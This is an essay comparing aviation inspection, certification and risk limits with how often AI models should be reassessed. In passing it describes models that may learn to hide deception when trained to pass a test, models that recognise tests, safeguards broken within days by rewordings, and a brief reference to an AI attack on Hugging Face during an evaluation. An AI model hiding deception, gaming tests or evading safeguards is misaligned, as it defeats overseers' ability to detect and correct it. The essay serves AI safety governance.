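Aviation has a rule for reassessing software tools, which don't wear out. Companies that write aircraft software often check it with other software, and a standard called DO-330 requires them to qualify such a tool before relying on it. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains when they can keep using an old qualification. If nothing has changed, the qualification is still valid. If only the tool's environment has changed, the company must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. If the tool itself has changed, the company must requalify whatever the change affects. Even a tiny change requires this if it alters what the tool's results prove.

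Under this rule, the old approval lapses unless the company can defend it. The EU Code mostly does the opposite, and lets a developer skip the six-month update for an unchanged model. Zietsman is promoting his own framework for AI documents and offers DO-330 only as an analogy. DO-330 would be unworkable if applied literally, since a model's surroundings change every week. But the analogy supports keeping a calendar limit for unchanged models and making the developer justify any exemption.

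Aircraft generally need more inspection as they age, but an AI model may need less if attackers can easily get a better model with weaker safeguards.

### After a bad result

When mechanics replace a cracked part, they remove the danger and can restart the count toward the next inspection. A developer that finds a dangerous capability usually leaves it in the model and adds safeguards, such as a filter or restrictions on who may use the model. Testing for the same capability again in six months then adds little, and the reassessment interval should depend on how often the safeguards fail.

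That could be very often. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, wrote in 2025 that protections against misuse tend to collapse within days or even minutes of a model's release. Suppose a safeguard lasts a week on average, and the developer repairs it whenever a test shows that it has failed. By the same arithmetic that airlines use for emergency equipment, the results would be:

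| Time between tests | Share of the time that the safeguard works |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 23% |
| 7 days | 63% |
| 17 hours | 95% |

At that failure rate, a developer needs automated checks that run all the time, plus a stronger safeguard.

Trying to remove the fault from the model has its own danger. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which publishes research on the dangers of advanced AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil. The essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but discovers a flat spare only when he needs it.

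Developers sometimes catch a model deceiving them in a test, which is an evident failure. If they then train the model to pass that test, it may stop deceiving people, or it may just get better at hiding the deception. The training can thus turn an evident failure into a hidden one, much as painting over a crack leaves the part weak and hides the crack from the next inspection. After training a model to correct a fault, a developer should therefore use different tests, including some that it never trains the model to pass.

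Airlines sometimes leave a known fault in place, as they did with the Boeing 787, which they switched off periodically to keep the fault from appearing. They could do this because engineers knew the fault would take 248 days to appear without a restart. Nobody can predict when the next trick that gets past an AI model's filter will appear.

### A fleet or a series of new types

Airbus could lengthen the A380's intervals because many airlines were flying the same design. An AI developer may replace its best model within months. If a developer sells a model for a year and reassesses it every six months, the developer gets two results before moving on to a model that may behave differently.

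Copies of an AI model are more alike than any two aircraft, because they all have the same weights. A dangerous trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, so a single incident can reveal a flaw they all share. But testing a thousand copies is the same as testing one copy a thousand times, so a developer can't treat them as independent samples, the way an airline roughly can when it examines 29 aircraft for a fault.

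If each new model is like a new aircraft type, certification may be a better comparison than periodic inspection. In certification, a regulator approves a design before anyone uses it commercially. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) applies this comparison to companies that modify other companies' models. Aviation regulators treat a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on things like weight, strength or reliability. A major change needs a supplemental certificate, and a fundamental redesign may need a completely new one. By analogy, a developer might make minor updates to a model with little or no oversight but have to repeat the full evaluation after a major one.

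Minor and major changes are harder to tell apart in AI models than in aircraft. The paper suggests several signs of a major change, one of which is that the modification used a lot of compute, for example 10% of the amount that brings a model under regulation. In Epoch AI's example, tripling a model's post-training changed it a lot but added only 2% to its total compute. The 10% rule would miss that change if the original model were right at the regulatory limit. Two of the paper's other signs, that someone has removed the safeguards or that the model has become much better at risky tasks, are probably more useful.

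Certifying the model in the first place is also difficult. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers of the most critical programs must trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. A neural network has no such code to trace, because its behaviour comes from training. Zietsman suggests certifying the written instructions that govern an AI system instead. Clear instructions are useful, but evaluators can't tell from them whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen.

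A safety case may be a more practical form of certification. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer doesn't have to explain every part of the model. But people who set out to argue that something is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites this criticism from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and says that a safety case can't replace a broad search for ways things could go wrong.

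A certified aircraft still needs inspections at set intervals. An AI developer could similarly assess each substantially new model in full, even if no assessment is due, and then reassess it at set intervals. The developer shouldn't give a new model a longer interval just because the previous model had a good record.

### Physics and forecasts

Engineers can calculate how a crack grows and check the result on a test airframe, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how a model's capabilities grow. Touzet and colleagues write that developers lack a first-principles blueprint of how a model works, because training fits its internal structure to data.

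The difference matters most when the acceptable risk is very small. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that a safety-critical aircraft function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours, whereas AI rules set no measurable limit of this kind. Engineers can't show that a system meets the aircraft limit just by running it, because they would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident, which is 340,000 years for one aircraft.

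Engineers can estimate an aircraft's risk of failure from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft has two independent systems, either of which can do the job, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. To support the figure for one system, engineers need 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which they can get by running 100 units for about four months.

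Multiplying the failure rates of two systems works only if they fail independently. A developer could put two filters around a model, each of which misses 1% of dangerous requests, and hope that only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If the same rewording gets requests past both filters, the true figure could be close to 1 in 100.

Tests of the model itself don't establish that the probability of danger is small either, because they give only a lower bound on what the model can do, as Collman and colleagues point out.

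Aviation's forecasts are sometimes poor, and the FAA had to shorten its first fan-blade interval within months. So a developer can set an interval without a good theory, as long as it starts with a short one and is willing to shorten it further. But this approach depends on the developer finding early mistakes before they do irreversible harm.

Aircraft designers also guard against wrong forecasts. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues found the same mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five industries they examined. They want it used for AI too, but concede nobody can yet give such firm guarantees for today's models.

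### Byrnes on high-reliability engineering

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this kind of engineering can be applied to much more advanced AI until people understand it far better. He used to work as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles, though he says he isn't an expert in their methods. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he sets out what those colleagues needed:

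- They knew exactly what the device should do in every situation that mattered.
- They knew the conditions it would face, such as heat, vibration or an enemy's interference.
- They had models that predicted the device's performance from the properties of its parts.
- They compared those predictions with detailed measurements from many tests, including realistic full-scale ones where possible.
- They built the device with great care, in an organisation that studied its faults and near misses.

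Periodic inspections follow from the third item. Engineers work out how parts fail and use this to decide how often to inspect them. If Byrnes is right, an AI developer that copies the inspections without understanding how its models fail has no such basis for deciding how often to inspect them.

His main example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written down what Bezos should do each day, because he and his employees had yet to invent much of the business. An AGI would also be valuable for what it invents, so nobody could fully specify in advance what it should do.

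Byrnes still thinks the engineers' methods are the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time, such as the instrument his colleagues built for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. But he doesn't know how to apply them to AGI.

He also rejects the idea that gradual progress makes trial and error safe. If physicists feared that a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they would learn little by first setting off one a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size. The same objection applies to extending AI reassessment intervals in small steps. An airline can extend an inspection interval from 750 hours to 825 because an engine at 825 hours is in much the same situation as one at 750, but an AI that has gained the power to act freely in the world is in a very different situation from one in a test environment.

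One reader of the essay argued that engineers could make AI very reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain hacks 99.99% of the time, even if that doesn't solve every problem. Byrnes answered that a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track may still crash in cold rain. The percentage also matters less when people are trying to make the system fail. A system that resists 99.99% of a million daily attempts still fails 100 times a day.

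Another reader suggested specifying only the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, which is Leveson's approach. Byrnes had anticipated a similar idea in the essay. He expects a capable AI to find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and thinks nobody knows how to make an AI reliably follow the spirit of the list. A third reader proposed putting the engineering effort into something simple, such as a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers could make the switch very reliable, but somebody would still have to notice in time that it was needed.

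Specifying only the bad outcomes works fairly well for dangerous capability tests. A developer can test whether a novice gets further towards a weapon with the model than without it, and doesn't need to know everything else the model should do. The objection is much stronger for tests of what an AI will do on its own. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was wrong about the test conditions. Regular scheduled tests are therefore easier to defend as a safeguard against misuse by people than against independent action by AI. Against independent action, a developer would do better to limit what the model can access than to rely on the next test.

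### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In aviation, the regulator decides what is safe enough and the company must prove that it complies. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found the same arrangement in nuclear power, food and medicine. But they found that AI companies chose both the acceptable level of risk and how to measure it, which they call an inversion of normal oversight. Their evidence dates from October 2024, but most AI developers still set their own reassessment intervals.

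Other industries often state the acceptable risk as a number. The first three figures below come from Behrens and Özcan, and the last two from the MIRI essay, whose refinery figure is very approximate.

| Event | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Failure of a critical aircraft system (US) | Less than 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Damage to a reactor's core (US) | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
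| Large release of radioactivity (US) | Less than 1 in a million per reactor per year |
| One death from a single hazard at a refinery | About 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Loss of the crew on a NASA mission | 1 in 270 per mission |

Without a number of this kind, it is hard to say whether six months between assessments is too long. Suppose a model on sale has a 20% chance of becoming dangerous in any given year, as outsiders find new ways to use it, and each month that nobody notices brings a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the developer runs perfect tests every six months, the danger goes unnoticed for three months on average. The risk is then 20% × 3 × 1% = 0.6% a year, or about 1 in 170. Testing every three months would halve the risk. To reach the refinery's figure of 1 in 10,000, which is for a single death rather than a catastrophe, the developer would have to do a full assessment every three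 days.

These inputs are invented, but changing them doesn't easily make the schedule practical. Even if the chance of catastrophe were ten times lower, the developer would still need an assessment every month. Putting safeguards in place early would probably be cheaper than assessing the model that often.

The engineer in the MIRI essay compares AI risk with a limit set during the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Arthur Compton decided that he would quit if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The lower figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer admits that the survey asked about the whole field rather than one project or one year, and that he is leaving out AI's benefits. He also points out that AI lacks the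 decades of failure data that engineers normally use, so the 5% is a summary of opinions. It can justify caution, but nobody could calculate a reassessment interval from it.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit for AI could, for example, forbid a model from raising the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a limit on capability. But applying such a limit requires estimating the risk, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that reliable methods are lacking and that companies may underestimate the risk, deliberately or not, to stay under a limit. The survey also concludes that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them.

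### What outsiders could check by late 2026

An airline can't extend an interval without its regulator's approval. Only an authorised inspector can sign off a light aircraft's annual inspection, and an aircraft due for inspection has to wait until the inspector has finished. An outside tester of AI models has much less power. Behrens and Özcan mention that the group testing OpenAI's o1 model for alignment didn't have enough time to do its tests properly.

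In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits of whole companies by independent experts with access to confidential information. They define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and they want the leading companies to reach the second soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

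The proposed timing for AI audits is close to an airline's inspection schedule. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, at set intervals. They would also review major changes and serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for anything that changes quickly. They would list the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse when an important one stopped being true, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and so might benefit from more audits, but the argument for outside checks doesn't depend on who does them.

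By the autumn of 2026, AI companies had promised more outside scrutiny, mostly voluntarily. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. On 29 September, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

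Neither the EU Code nor New York's RAISE Act appears to require a developer to get outside approval for its reassessment interval. The Code's provision for independent testing applies only to companies that choose to sign. The RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

A regulator's approval doesn't guarantee safety, as the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 showed. AI regulators might also know less than the companies they oversee and approve whatever those companies propose. But a regulator with the power to refuse can at least make a company produce its evidence, and a company that wants to release a model next week shouldn't be the only judge of whether its assessment is overdue.

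### Grounding and recall

After the fan-blade accident in 2018, any airline that hadn't inspected its oldest blades within 20 days had to stop flying the aircraft. A company that runs a model on its own computers can act faster, because it can switch the model off for everybody at once. But it can't switch off copies made from weights that it has published or that somebody has stolen. Anybody who has those weights can keep using them, remove the safeguards and pass them on.

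A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to make its last assessment before release cover the model's whole useful life. Suppose outsiders' tools and prompts double a fixed model's capability each year, and people will use the model for three years. It could become eight times as capable, so the developer should publish it only if its capability at release is below an eighth of the dangerous level. Both the rate and the three years are guesses, and a developer that guesses too low can't correct the mistake later, because a published model, unlike an airliner, can't be brought back for repair.

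*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* recommends that any rules on reducing a model's risks require the original developer to consider how others might modify it. It also describes how EU food companies must know whom they bought each product from and whom they sold it to, so they can trace a contaminated batch. Websites that host models could record who downloads them, but those records would be of little use once people shared copies.

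Reassessing a published model is still useful. If testers find that it has become dangerous, they can warn the people who defend against attacks, hosts can stop offering it, and the developer can hold back its next model. But these steps only limit the damage, so a calendar limit is much less useful after publication than before it.

### Which parts of the comparison survive

The ratings below are inferences from the six differences and the earlier cases.

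| Aircraft practice | Does it carry over to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Setting several limits and acting on the first one reached | Yes | Training and outsiders' methods advance at different speeds |
| Inspecting after an incident or modification | Yes | Either can make an old result wrong at once |
| Needing outside approval for a longer interval | Yes, though few developers do it | A company has an interest in longer intervals in both industries |
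| Calendar limits | With changes | They guard against better tools and elicitation instead of corrosion |
| Usage limits | With changes | Training changes a model, but running it doesn't |
| Inspecting when an indicator moves | With changes | A low score is weak evidence, partly because a model may recognise the test |
| Calculating the interval from the rate of growth | With changes | The result is a rough upper limit, because the rate is uncertain |
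| Starting the count again after a repair | Mostly not | Safeguards leave the capability in place and can fail themselves |
| Using a fleet's record to lengthen an interval | Not for a new model | Each new model is closer to a new aircraft type |
| Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a billion hours | No | Nobody can build up the figure from a model's parts |
| Grounding | Only for models that the developer hosts | Nobody can recall published or stolen weights |
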